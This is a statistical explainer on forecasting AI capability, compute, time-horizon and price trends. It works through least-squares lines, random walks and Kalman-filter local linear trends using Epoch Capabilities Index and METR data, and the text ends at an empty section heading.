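# Forecasting AI compute, benchmark and cost trends with time-varying growth rates

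## The AI series being forecast and why they are hard to extrapolate

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) rely on a few data series: how much computation goes into training a model, how well models do on tests, how long a task they can finish, and what a given level of performance costs. Forecasters usually fit a straight line to a series on a logarithmic scale and extend it, which assumes that the growth rate stays constant throughout the past and the forecast. Other methods, which economists use for inflation and output, estimate a growth rate that can change over time. Whether those methods forecast AI any better depends a good deal on the data series, which are short, uneven and partly guesswork.

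### Growth rates, doubling times and annual factors

A quantity y that grows at a constant rate g reaches y(t) = y(0)·e^(g·t) after t years. Taking natural logarithms gives ln y(t) = ln y(0) + g·t, so constant growth is a straight line on a log scale, and its slope g is the change in ln y per year. A bend in the line means that the growth rate has changed.

The same rate has two more familiar forms. The annual factor, e^g, is the number by which the series multiplies in a year. The doubling time in years is ln 2 / g, where ln 2 is about 0.693. For example, a series with a doubling time of 131 days doubles 365/131 = 2.79 times a year, so it multiplies by 2^2.79, or about 7, each year, and its growth rate is 2.79 × 0.693 = 1.93.

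| Doubling time | Growth rate g (per year) | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 9 months | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| 7 months | 1.19 | 3.3 |
| 131 days | 1.93 | 6.9 |
| 4 months | 2.08 | 8.0 |
| 3 months | 2.77 | 16.0 |

Doubling times are easy to picture but can mislead when comparing changes in growth. Shortening the doubling time from nine months to eight adds 0.12 to g, while shortening it from four months to three adds 0.69. Models of changing growth therefore use g and convert to doubling times at the end.

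### Four kinds of series

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Each data point is one model, with a release date and a compute figure. If a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of text in its training data, outsiders can calculate the figure at roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word). Otherwise, they have to estimate it from more limited evidence. The research organisation Epoch AI makes such estimates and grades its confidence in each entry. Its mid-2026 table lists the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP with the grade "Confident". It lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 and xAI's Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10^26, both graded "Speculative". The table has no compute figure for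 any of the models that overtook GPT-5 in Epoch's capability ranking, which are the ones forecasters most want data on.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score per model. A single benchmark cannot track progress for long because weak models all score near 0% and strong ones all score near 100%, so it separates only the models in between. Epoch AI therefore combines benchmarks of different difficulty. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. In the simplest version, the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))), an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% where capability equals difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all the C, D and s values together. Each ECI data point consists of a model's release date and its estimated C, rescaled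 to a convenient range. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. By mid-2026, the index drew on over 50 benchmarks and covered 168 models.

Forecasters don't take the logarithm of ECI because the S-curve in its formula already makes it, in effect, a logarithmic scale. Each extra point of capability adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark, whether the model is weak or strong. Epoch AI therefore treats the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should count as much as one from 140 to 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon (the next series), so linear growth in ECI meant exponential growth in the time horizon. At that rate, 15 points a year would be three doublings, or a factor of eight.

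The ECI scale also has an arbitrary zero, because its scores are set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Adding 1,000 to every score would change nothing about the models, but it would greatly reduce any percentage growth rate. Growth in ECI is therefore measured in points per year, and even those figures are meaningful only when compared with other periods of the same index.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of task that an AI system can complete. According to The Indian Express, it hired expert software developers to do a set of programming tasks, recorded how long they took, and gave the same tasks to AI agents, which are systems built to work on their own for minutes or hours. METR plots each agent's success rate against task length to find its time horizon, usually the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Each data point pairs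 an agent's release date with its horizon. Task length is the time a human needs, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. Horizons have doubled about every seven months over the whole series, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. More recently they have doubled every three to four months, or grown 8 to 16 times a year. The tasks cover only programming and AI research, and some critics doubt that METR measures even those correctly.

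The price of a fixed capability falls over time, so g is negative and the doubling time becomes a halving time. For example, a price that drops to a tenth in a year has g = −2.30 and halves every 110 days. To build the series, a forecaster chooses a threshold, such as a particular score on a particular benchmark, and at each date records the lowest price of any model on sale that reaches it, usually in dollars per million tokens. The series gains a data point whenever a seller undercuts the previous lowest price. A different threshold gives a different series. List prices also may not follow the cost of running a model, and a model with a low price per token may use many more tokens per answer.

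### Few points, and noisy ones

Most AI trend lines are fitted to a record series, which includes only models that beat every earlier one on release. This keeps small, cheap models from pulling down a line meant to follow the frontier, but it discards most of the data. Of the 168 models in the mid-2026 index, Epoch AI counts 18 that ever held the lead, starting with GPT-4. These record-setting models also arrived at very uneven intervals. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, whereas the median lead since then has been about seven weeks. The record series has two models in its first twelve months and nine in the twelve months to 9 June 2026.

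Selecting only record-setters also introduces a bias. A model joins the series when its *estimated* score passes the previous best, so models with overestimated scores are more likely to be included. An overestimated score then makes it harder for the next model to set a record. Some of the margins are very small. In Epoch AI's edition of 1 September 2026, Claude 3 Opus beats GPT-4 by 0.3 points, while the uncertainty interval around GPT-4's score alone is about nine points wide. The set of record-setters can also change between editions. Claude Fable 5 trails GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.3 points in the mid-2026 table but leads it by 0.8 in the September one, so it is a record-setter only in the later edition.

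That reversal happened because the whole index is refitted whenever a benchmark or model is added, which can change the scores of older models that nobody has retested. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in the edition with models up to December 2025, 153.8 in mid-2026 and 153.3 in September. The method has also changed. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version with better-justified uncertainty estimates. Anyone who tests forecasting methods on past data from today's table is therefore using numbers that no forecaster had at the time.

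The scores of the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), are fixed 20 points apart. The index must therefore rise by 20 points in the 413 days between them, or 17.7 points a year, however fast or slow progress really was. New data can change only the growth before and after that period, relative to the growth within it.

Tests can also run out of hard tasks. GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, scored 20% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 70% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro*, a later comparison page, lists the best scores by any model as 100% and 99%. When scores are this high, a benchmark can show that a new model is good, but not how good. The index can tolerate losing such benchmarks as long as somebody keeps supplying harder ones. The time horizon has a similar weakness. If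 an agent succeeds at nearly every task in the set, there is no task length at which it fails half the time, so the estimate has to be extrapolated beyond the longest tasks. Both measurements are worst at the newest data points, where a forecast begins.

### The half-year ECI data set

The worked examples all use one small series, the best ECI score to date at the end of each half-year from March 2023 to March 2026. Using equal time steps keeps the arithmetic simple but leaves out more than half of the models that set a record. As a check, the two right-hand columns show the same models' scores in two of Epoch's editions of the ECI.

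| End of | Best model | Value used | Edition with models to December 2025 | Edition of 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| September 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.9 | 126.6 | 126.5 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 136.4 | 136.6 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.9 | 144.0 | 144.6 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
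| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | not yet released | 158.6 |

Every value used is within a point of the figures in both editions. The March 2026 value comes from the mid-2026 table, which lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.9. The September 2026 value is 167, the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It is excluded from every fit and used to judge the forecasts. It comes from a later edition than the rest and could easily be off by a point, since Lee gives 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

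The series has only seven values, and only six are separate measurements, because the September 2023 value repeats GPT-4's score, including any error in it. The half-yearly gains are 0, 1.1, 9.7, 8.3, 5.1 and 7.9 points. They total 32.1 points over three years, an average of 10.7 points a year.

Those gains depend heavily on the date assigned to one model. Epoch AI's September 2026 edition dates the first Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025, but its earlier edition gives 9 April. With the April date, the best score at the end of March 2025 would be 142.3, from OpenAI's o1. The gain before that point would fall from 8.3 to 5.7 and the gain after it would rise from 5.1 to 7.7, so the series would show an acceleration instead of a slowdown.

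### Drift, a jump in level, and a break in growth

A series can depart from a straight line in three ways that call for different forecasts. Its growth rate may drift, changing a little in every period. Its level may jump once and then keep growing at the old rate. Or its growth rate may switch to a new value and stay there. Statisticians call the two sudden changes structural breaks, and the date of a break is its breakpoint.

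Here are three invented series, each with a growth rate of 5 points per half-year at the start:

| Half-year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Forecast for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 100 | 105 | 110.6 | 116.8 | 123.6 | 131 | 160.6 |
| Jump in level | 100 | 105 | 110 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 151 |
| Break in growth | 100 | 105 | 110 | 117 | 124 | 131 | 159 |

All three series stand at 131 after five half-years. The last column extends each one by two years at its latest growth rate, and the resulting forecasts differ by almost 10 points. The series are easy to tell apart with exact data, but very hard to tell apart when each value has an error of two or three points. Mistaking a one-off jump for a break in the trend causes the largest forecast error, because the forecaster then projects the gain as if it would recur every period.

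This problem arises in the real index in the middle of 2024, with the gain of 9.7 points. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out at the end of that half-year. Epoch AI fits one line to the record-setting models of the older type, which rises 6 points a year, and another to the record-setting reasoning models, which rises 14 points a year. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out, the second line is already 4.7 points above the first. If these fits are right, the index jumped and began to grow faster at the same time.

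The flat start may also partly reflect when the series begins. In the edition with models to December 2025, GPT-4 is 7 points ahead of GPT-3.5, which it dates to March 2022. The estimate for GPT-3.5 is very uncertain, but it suggests that the data set begins just after a large jump and that some of the near-standstill in 2023 was other developers catching up with GPT-4. A series that began a year earlier would show a milder acceleration.

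Claude Fable 5.2 has set a record of 174 on the index, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November 2026. That is 7 points above the value for the end of September, six weeks earlier. A single new score is not enough to tell whether this is a jump or the start of faster growth, or how much of it, if any, comes from re-estimation of the index.

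## Forecasting with one fixed growth rate

A straight-line forecast requires only two estimates, the line's height and its slope. With seven data points, that is a considerable advantage over more complex models.

### The least-squares line

The model is y = a + g·t + e, where g is the growth rate and e is the gap between a data point and the line. For compute, prices and time horizons, y is a natural logarithm, while for the ECI it is the score itself. Least squares chooses a and g to make the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible, which gives

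g = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are the average date and the average value. Each point's influence on the slope grows with its distance from the average date, so the first and last points matter most and a point exactly in the middle doesn't matter at all.

In the half-year ECI data, the dates run from 0 (March 2023) to 6 (March 2026), so t̄ is 3 and ȳ is 138.27. The numerator is 162.7 and the denominator is 28, so the slope is 5.81 points per half-year, or 11.6 points a year. The line reaches 138.27 + 4 × 5.81 = 161.5 in September 2026.

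A prediction interval starts from s, the typical size of the gaps, or residuals. It is the square root of their summed squares divided by n − 2, and here it is 3.59 points. The standard error of a forecast for date t* is

s·√(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²)

The 1 stands for the scatter of the new point, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows as the forecast moves away from the data. For September 2026 the three terms are 1, 0.14 and 0.57, so the standard error is 4.70 points. With so few data points, a 95% interval needs the Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution and gives a multiplier of 2.57. The interval runs from 149 to 174. The outcome, 167, is inside it and 5.5 points above the forecast.

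The formula is valid only if the residuals are independent and scatter around a fixed line. Under that assumption, a score above the line does not raise the forecast for the next score, because the series is expected to return to the line immediately. In March 2026 the best ECI score was 2.2 points above the line, so the forecast gain for the following half-year was only 3.6 points, compared with an average gain of 7.75 points over the previous four half-years.

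| End of | Best score | Line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 125.8 | 120.8 | +5.0 |
| September 2023 | 125.8 | 126.7 | −0.9 |
| March 2024 | 126.9 | 132.5 | −5.6 |
| September 2024 | 136.6 | 138.3 | −1.7 |
| March 2025 | 144.9 | 144.1 | +0.8 |
| September 2025 | 150.0 | 149.9 | +0.1 |
| March 2026 | 157.9 | 155.7 | +2.2 |

The first residual is positive, the next three are negative, and the last three are positive. A straight line fitted to an upward-bending curve produces this pattern because the line is too low at both ends and too high in between. This suggests that growth was below 11.6 points a year early on and above it later.

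But seven residuals are too few to prove much. If four positive and three negative residuals were ordered at random, one ordering in five would be at least as clumped as this one. The pattern also depends heavily on the first residual, +5.0 for GPT-4, which The Decoder calls "a genuine outlier at launch".

### The random walk with constant growth

A second fixed-growth method drops the permanent line. Each value equals the previous value plus a constant growth g plus a random shock:

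y(t) = y(t−1) + g + shock

A shock now stays in the series permanently. If a laboratory finds a better training method and the record jumps by five points, later models start from the higher level. The forecast therefore starts from the last observed value rather than from a trend line.

The estimate of g is the average of the past changes. The values between the first and last cancel, leaving (157.9 − 125.8)/6 = 5.35 points per half-year, or 10.7 a year. The forecast for September 2026 is 157.9 + 5.35, or about 163.3. It missed by less than four points, even though its growth rate is lower than the least-squares line's, because it starts from a higher value.

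Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived how the errors of this method grow. Suppose that the shocks are independent with variance σ², that the forecaster has m past changes, and that the forecast is for τ periods ahead. The future value is y + gτ plus τ new shocks, and the forecast is y + ĝτ, where ĝ is the estimated growth rate. The error is the difference:

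error = τ(g − ĝ) + the sum of τ future shocks

An average of m changes has variance σ²/m, so the first part of the error has variance τ²σ²/m. The second part has variance τσ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the total variance is the sum, σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term would remain even if the forecaster knew the growth rate exactly. The τ²/m term comes from estimating that rate, and it becomes the larger of the two when the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover. With three years of ECI data, uncertainty about the average growth rate is therefore the larger source of error in any forecast beyond three years. The forecaster must also estimate σ from the same few changes, so the interval again uses the Student t distribution, with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

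| | Least-squares line | Random walk with constant growth |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, points a year | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| Forecast for September 2026 | 161.5 | 163.3 |
| 95% interval | 149 to 174 | 152 to 174 |
| Forecast for March 2028 | 178.9 | 179.3 |
| 95% interval | 163 to 195 | 153 to 206 |

The two forecasts for March 2028 are almost the same, but the random walk's interval is about 70% wider because its shocks accumulate. The random walk's interval is more credible if the scatter comes from actual advances, which last, and the line's is more credible if it comes from errors in measuring models' scores, which are temporary. If the latest score, from March 2026, is measured one point too high, the random walk's September forecast rises by 1.17 points and the line's by only 0.57.

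Both intervals for September 2026 also extend well below the existing record of 157.9. The best score to date can't fall unless Epoch AI re-estimates the index, so part of each interval covers almost impossible outcomes. Symmetric errors therefore describe a record series poorly over short horizons.

### A test on 53 technologies

AI series are too short to test the error formula, so the evidence for it comes from older technologies, whose series were often only 15 or 20 points long. Farmer and Lafond collected yearly cost data for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. At each past date, they estimated growth and volatility using only the five most recent yearly changes, then forecast every later year in the series. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead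 or less. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could pool all the technologies in one test.

The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as τ + τ²/m predicts, but they were about twice as large. The authors attribute this to positive correlation between successive changes, meaning that good years tend to follow good years. They let each change include a fraction θ of the previous period's shock, and using θ = 0.63 for every technology matched the errors over the whole 20 years. When they instead estimated θ from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25, too low to explain the errors. They concede that using the same θ for every technology is probably wrong in detail.

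Their correction matters more for the interval than for the forecast. Using the correlation to adjust the forecasts cut the errors by only a few percent. But on the ECI data, with θ = 0.63, the correction widens the March 2028 interval from ±27 points to about ±34. The ±34 is rough because the corrected formula is inaccurate with so few data points.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept falling as they lengthened the window of past data from 4 changes to 16, which is the most useful result for choosing a method. If growth rates were drifting a lot, old data would eventually have made the forecasts worse. The longest window did best even though some of the series clearly contain structural breaks and the errors include their effects.

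Using data beyond a technology's past costs may not improve forecasts much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time alone with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' errors had the same sign and a similar size.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI. Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies after seeing each full series, and left out those whose improvement petered out. A forecaster at the time could not have done this. The fastest technology they kept was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by 0.84 a year on the natural log scale. METR's time horizons have grown by between 1.3 and 2.9 a year on the same scale, depending on the period. Faster technologies were also more volatile in the older data, which is a reason to expect larger forecast errors for AI.

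### The start date decides the answer

A forecaster must choose where the series begins before fitting a growth rate. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), suggested that time horizons might have started growing faster in 2024. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January 2026, it published doubling times for three start dates. The last column extends each rate for two years from the 320-minute time horizon that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

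| Models since | Doubling time, new tasks | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth rate per year, new tasks | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 195.8 days | 1.29 | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 165.3 days | 1.93 | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 108.9 days | 2.86 | about 1,600 hours |

The forecasts range from less than two weeks of human work to about 40 weeks, at 40 hours a week. All three use the same organisation's data and method. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but that interval reflects which tasks were in the test, not the choice of start date. The doubling times since 2019 and since 2024 both lie outside it.

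The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. The new set cut the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This made the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, even though most of the AI models were the same. An online chart by Dror Poleg, based on METR's results for 26 models up to April 2026, lists similar doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and about 129 since 2023.

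The ECI forecast is just as sensitive to which data points are included. Dropping the March 2023 point, which has the same value as the next one, raises the least-squares slope from 11.6 to 13.6 points a year and the September 2026 forecast from 161.5 to 164.2. Starting the fit in March 2024 gives a slope of 15.1 points a year and a forecast of 165.9.

Epoch AI's line for reasoning models starts in September 2024 and is fitted to 13 record-setting models. It gives 165.3 for 3 September 2026, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8, which contains the outcome of 167. To build the interval, Epoch refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and combines the results with the scatter of models around each line. The interval is less than half as wide as the 90% interval from the seven half-year values, which runs from 152 to 171. Epoch has more points, and they lie closer to a straight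 line, but its interval also leaves out any uncertainty about whether the line should start in September 2024.

Choosing a start date is already an informal model of changing growth. A forecaster who fits a line only to data since 2024 in effect assumes that growth changed once, suddenly, at the start of 2024, and won't change again before the forecast ends. There may be good grounds for this assumption, such as the arrival of reasoning models. Usually, though, the forecaster chooses the date after looking at the chart, and the published interval doesn't account for the possibility that the date is wrong.

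New candidates for a start date also keep appearing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate includes models Anthropic had not released. He concedes that, with public models alone, one could still argue for a single step up and an otherwise unchanged rate. A forecaster who accepts the finding should start a new trend line in October 2025, but would have very few data points to fit it to.

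### One record-setter can change the slope

Fitting the trend only to record-setting models makes the problem worse, because an early outlier pulls the line towards itself and also excludes later models that score lower.

For example, Epoch AI's line for the older, non-reasoning models rests on ten record-setting models. The original GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the other nine came out between February 2024 and February 2025. A least-squares fit to Epoch AI's published scores gives 6.4 points a year with the original GPT-4 and 10.8 without it. If the original is left out, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the first GPT-4 Turbo become record-setters, and adding them gives 9.5. So roughly half of the apparent acceleration, from 6 points a year to 14, depends on whether the fit includes the original GPT-4. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and found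 growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024, although it warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

The newest data points can distort a fitted growth rate as much as the oldest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could move the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. Measured from o1, which had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, 8 hours would mean a doubling time of 116 days, and 20 hours would mean 85 days. One task could therefore determine whether the trend shows steady growth since 2023 or a marked acceleration.

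A partial remedy is to refit the line to many random resamples of the models and report the range of slopes. This shows how much the slope depends on one outlier, but not whether the outlier was a measurement error or an actual advance.

### The case for a fixed growth rate

The main reason to keep using a fixed growth rate is that estimates of anything else from so few points are imprecise. For n evenly spaced points, the variance of the estimated slope is s² divided by n(n² − 1)/12. That divisor is 28 for seven points and 5 for four, so dropping the first three ECI values makes the variance of the slope 5.6 times as large if the scatter stays the same. A somewhat outdated growth rate estimated from all the data can easily give better forecasts than an up-to-date one estimated from half of them.

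Letting the line bend has a similar drawback. Adding a t² term to the ECI fit takes one more parameter and removes most of the pattern in the residuals. A curvature this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if growth were constant. The curve's forecast for September 2026 is 169.6, which is closer to the outcome than the line's. By March 2029, however, the curve reaches 242, with a 95% interval of about 61 points either side, while the line reaches 191. The curve's growth rate has by then risen to 36 points a year. Few people would accept the curve's forecast, and the only evidence for it is the curvature in seven data points.

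A fixed trend is also easy to check, because anybody with the data can reproduce it in a spreadsheet. When two forecasters disagree, they can usually see that they chose different start dates or different models. If the trend stops holding, new data points visibly depart from the line. With a more flexible model, forecasters can make the same judgements through settings that few readers will examine.

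A fixed trend understates the uncertainty in a forecast for a distant date, because the formula for its interval assumes the growth rate won't change. The line's forecast for March 2029, for example, has a 95% interval of 19 points either side.

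## A growth rate that changes gradually: the local linear trend

The local linear trend is a less drastic way to allow for changing growth than starting a new trend line in 2024. It lets the growth rate change a little in every period, so data gradually lose influence as they age. The forecaster has to decide how much the growth rate tends to change instead of when it changed.

### Three equations

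The model has one equation for the data, one for the level of the series and one for its growth rate:

y(t) = m(t) + e(t)

m(t) = m(t−1) + g(t) + u(t)

g(t) = g(t−1) + w(t)

Here y is the published score, m is the true level and g is the growth rate. The other three terms are random, independent of one another and zero on average. Suppose one of them equals one point in a single half-year and zero in every other. If it is e, a measurement error, one score is a point too high and the next is unaffected. If it is u, a shock to the level, that score and all later scores are a point higher. If it is w, growth is one point per half-year higher from then on, so the series is one point higher after one half-year, two after two and three after three. The first affected score is one point higher in all three cases, so a forecaster needs later scores to distinguish them.

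The variance of w is the drift variance, q. Setting q to zero makes growth constant, and the two fixed-growth methods are special cases of the resulting model. If u is also always zero, the true level is a straight line with scores scattered around it, which is the least-squares model. *Gaussian Process Kernels for Popular State-Space Time Series Models* (Grigorievskiy and Karhunen, 2016) works through the algebra of this case. If e rather than u is always zero, the model is the random walk with constant growth.

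Many authors put g(t−1) in the second equation instead of g(t). This is the same model with each growth rate labelled one period earlier.

### Uneven gaps between releases

AI companies release models at irregular intervals, and the growth rate can change more over a long gap than over a short one. The continuous-time version of the model accounts for this by letting the growth rate follow Brownian motion, a random walk with infinitely small steps. The change in the growth rate over a gap of length Δ then has variance qΔ. The level is the integral of the growth rate over time, so it follows an *integrated* Brownian motion.

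A change in growth that happens a time s before the end of the gap affects the level for a time s, so it moves the level by s times the size of the change. Integrating the variances, q·s², from 0 to Δ gives the variance of the level, qΔ³/3. Integrating q·s over the same range gives the covariance between level and growth, qΔ²/2.

| | Level | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Level | qΔ³/3 | qΔ²/2 |
| Growth | qΔ²/2 | qΔ |

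Shocks to the level itself add their own variance, in proportion to Δ, to the top-left entry.

The level's drift variance grows with the cube of the gap between records, so long gaps add much more uncertainty than short ones. GPT-4 held the ECI record for 352 days, whereas a typical gap is seven weeks. Over the longer gap, the variance in growth is about seven times as large, but the drift variance in the level is about 370 times as large. Changes in level and growth are also correlated, so a level that is unexpectedly high after a long gap suggests that growth has risen too.

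Grigorievskiy and Karhunen use a simpler version that gives the level and growth independent shocks, each with variance proportional to Δ. It is easier to program, but its results depend on how the forecaster divides time. Splitting a one-year gap into two half-years changes the variance of the level at the end, even if no new data arrive in the middle. The full set of terms gives the same variance either way.

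If an observation is missing, the model carries its forecast forward with growing uncertainty. *Kalman Filtering and Smoothing for Improving Precision in Horvitz–Thompson Estimation* (Lee, Rempala and Schnell, 2026) does this for COVID-19 infections at Ohio State University, where nobody was tested on some days. A gap in a record series is different, because the forecaster knows that no AI model released during the gap beat the record. Fitting the trend only to the dates of new records loses this information. The half-year ECI data include it as a gain of zero for the six months to September 2023.

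### Predict, compare, correct

The true level and growth rate are never observed, so the forecaster keeps an estimate of each, along with its variance. After every new score, the Kalman filter updates these estimates in three steps:

1. **Predict.** Add the estimated growth to the estimated level to forecast the next score. Increase the variance of the growth estimate by q, because growth may have changed since the last score.
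2. **Compare.** Subtract the forecast from the actual score.
3. **Correct.** Move each estimate by a fraction of the difference. The fraction is larger when the old estimate is uncertain and smaller when the new data are noisy.

The half-year ECI data make a simple example if the scores have no measurement error. Each gain then equals growth plus a random shock, and growth is the only unknown. In this example, the shocks have variance 9 (a standard deviation of 3 points), q is 1, and the forecaster expects growth of 4 points per half-year, with variance 4, before seeing any data. These values are illustrative and keep the arithmetic easy. Estimating q from so few points is difficult and requires separate methods.

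GPT-4 still held the record in September 2023, so the first gain was 0. The predicted gain was 4, so the actual gain differed from the prediction by 0 − 4 = −4. The variance of growth rose from 4 to 4 + 1 = 5 before the update. The weight on new data was therefore 5/(5 + 9) = 0.36, and the new growth estimate was 4 − 0.36 × 4 = 2.6. Its variance was (1 − 0.36) × 5 = 3.2, which is the starting point for the next half-year. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with q = 0.

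| Half-year to | Gain | Predicted gain | Weight on new data | Growth estimate | Growth estimate if q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| March 2024 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.32 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| September 2024 | 9.7 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| March 2025 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 0.29 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| September 2025 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 0.29 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| March 2026 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 0.28 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

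Adding the last growth estimate to the March 2026 score gives a forecast of 157.9 + 6.1 = 164.0 for September 2026, with a 95% interval of 157 to 171. The actual score was 167. The random walk with constant growth gave 163.3, so letting the growth rate drift made the forecast slightly more accurate, but one forecast is almost no evidence about which method is better.

The weight on new data falls at first because each gain makes the growth estimate more certain. It then levels off at 0.28, where the information in each new gain offsets the uncertainty that q adds. With q = 0, the weight keeps falling and is down to 0.12 by March 2026.

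A weight of 0.28 also makes the model slow to follow a sudden change. If growth jumped to a new rate and stayed there, the estimate would move about 28% of the way there after one half-year, 48% after two and 73% after four. A larger q would speed this up, but it would also make the estimate more sensitive to random shocks.

A rising estimate of the growth rate does not necessarily mean that growth is accelerating. The estimates in the last column of the table are based on constant growth, yet they rise from 2.4 to 5.0 because each new gain improves the estimate of a fixed but unknown number. *KFAS* (2016), a paper on software for fitting these models, points out the same behaviour in an example with a constant slope.

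The final estimate depends little on the most doubtful inputs. Starting from a growth rate of 0 instead of 4 lowers the estimate from 6.1 to 5.7. Dating Gemini 2.5 Pro to April 2025 instead of March raises it only to 6.3. The filter averages over several half-years, so moving a few points of progress from one half-year to the next makes little difference.

### What hindsight adds

The Kalman filter estimates growth at each date from the data available up to then. The Kalman smoother then works backwards through the series and revises every estimate using later data as well. The two methods produce very different estimates for the same period. In the table below, the figure after each ± is one standard deviation.

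| Half-year to | Growth estimated at the time | Growth estimated in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 2.6 ± 1.8 | 4.1 ± 1.3 |
| March 2024 | 2.1 ± 1.7 | 4.6 ± 1.3 |
| September 2024 | 4.4 ± 1.6 | 5.4 ± 1.3 |
| March 2025 | 5.5 ± 1.6 | 5.8 ± 1.3 |
| September 2025 | 5.4 ± 1.6 | 5.9 ± 1.4 |
| March 2026 | 6.1 ± 1.6 | 6.1 ± 1.6 |

Growth rises steadily from the start when estimated from the full data, but with only the data available at the time, it seemed to be falling until March 2024. A forecaster using this model that month would have predicted a score of 129.0 for September, and the actual score was 136.6. A chart of smoothed growth therefore makes progress look much more predictable than it was, because the estimate for early 2024 reflects the reasoning models released later that year. Testing a forecasting method on smoothed estimates is a mistake for the same reason, since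 it gives the method information from after the forecast date.

Lee and colleagues prove that, for the same q, smoothing never increases the variance of the estimated level, and the same is true of growth. But smoothing cannot improve the last growth estimate, because there is no later data to use. Forecasts start from that estimate, which is the least certain of the six after smoothing. Its 95% interval runs from about 6 to 18 points a year, which includes the slopes of both Epoch AI trend lines.

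Economists have long had this problem with the output gap, which is the difference between what an economy produces and its estimated trend. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, found that later revisions to the gap were about as large as the gap itself. Corrections to the published data caused some of the revision, but most of it came from unreliable estimates of the trend at the end of the sample. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* reports that revisions to the Fed's own estimates are still as large as the gap.

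These findings are a reason not to treat the latest growth estimate as a measurement. However, *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* argues that an inaccurate estimate can still be informative if the true value falls within its stated uncertainty. For AI growth rates, the interval around the latest estimate is therefore more useful than the estimate itself.

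Even with more data, the estimate of the current growth rate can still depend heavily on the method. *The kinematics of global warming* (Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés, 2026) applied four methods to five global temperature records, most of them monthly since 1880 and each with well over a thousand observations. The methods' average estimates of total warming were close, at 1.36 to 1.45 °C. Their estimates of the current rate of warming differed by a factor of almost two, from 0.28 °C per decade for a curve with constant acceleration since 1970 to 0.54 °C per decade for a flexible local fit.

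### How uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon

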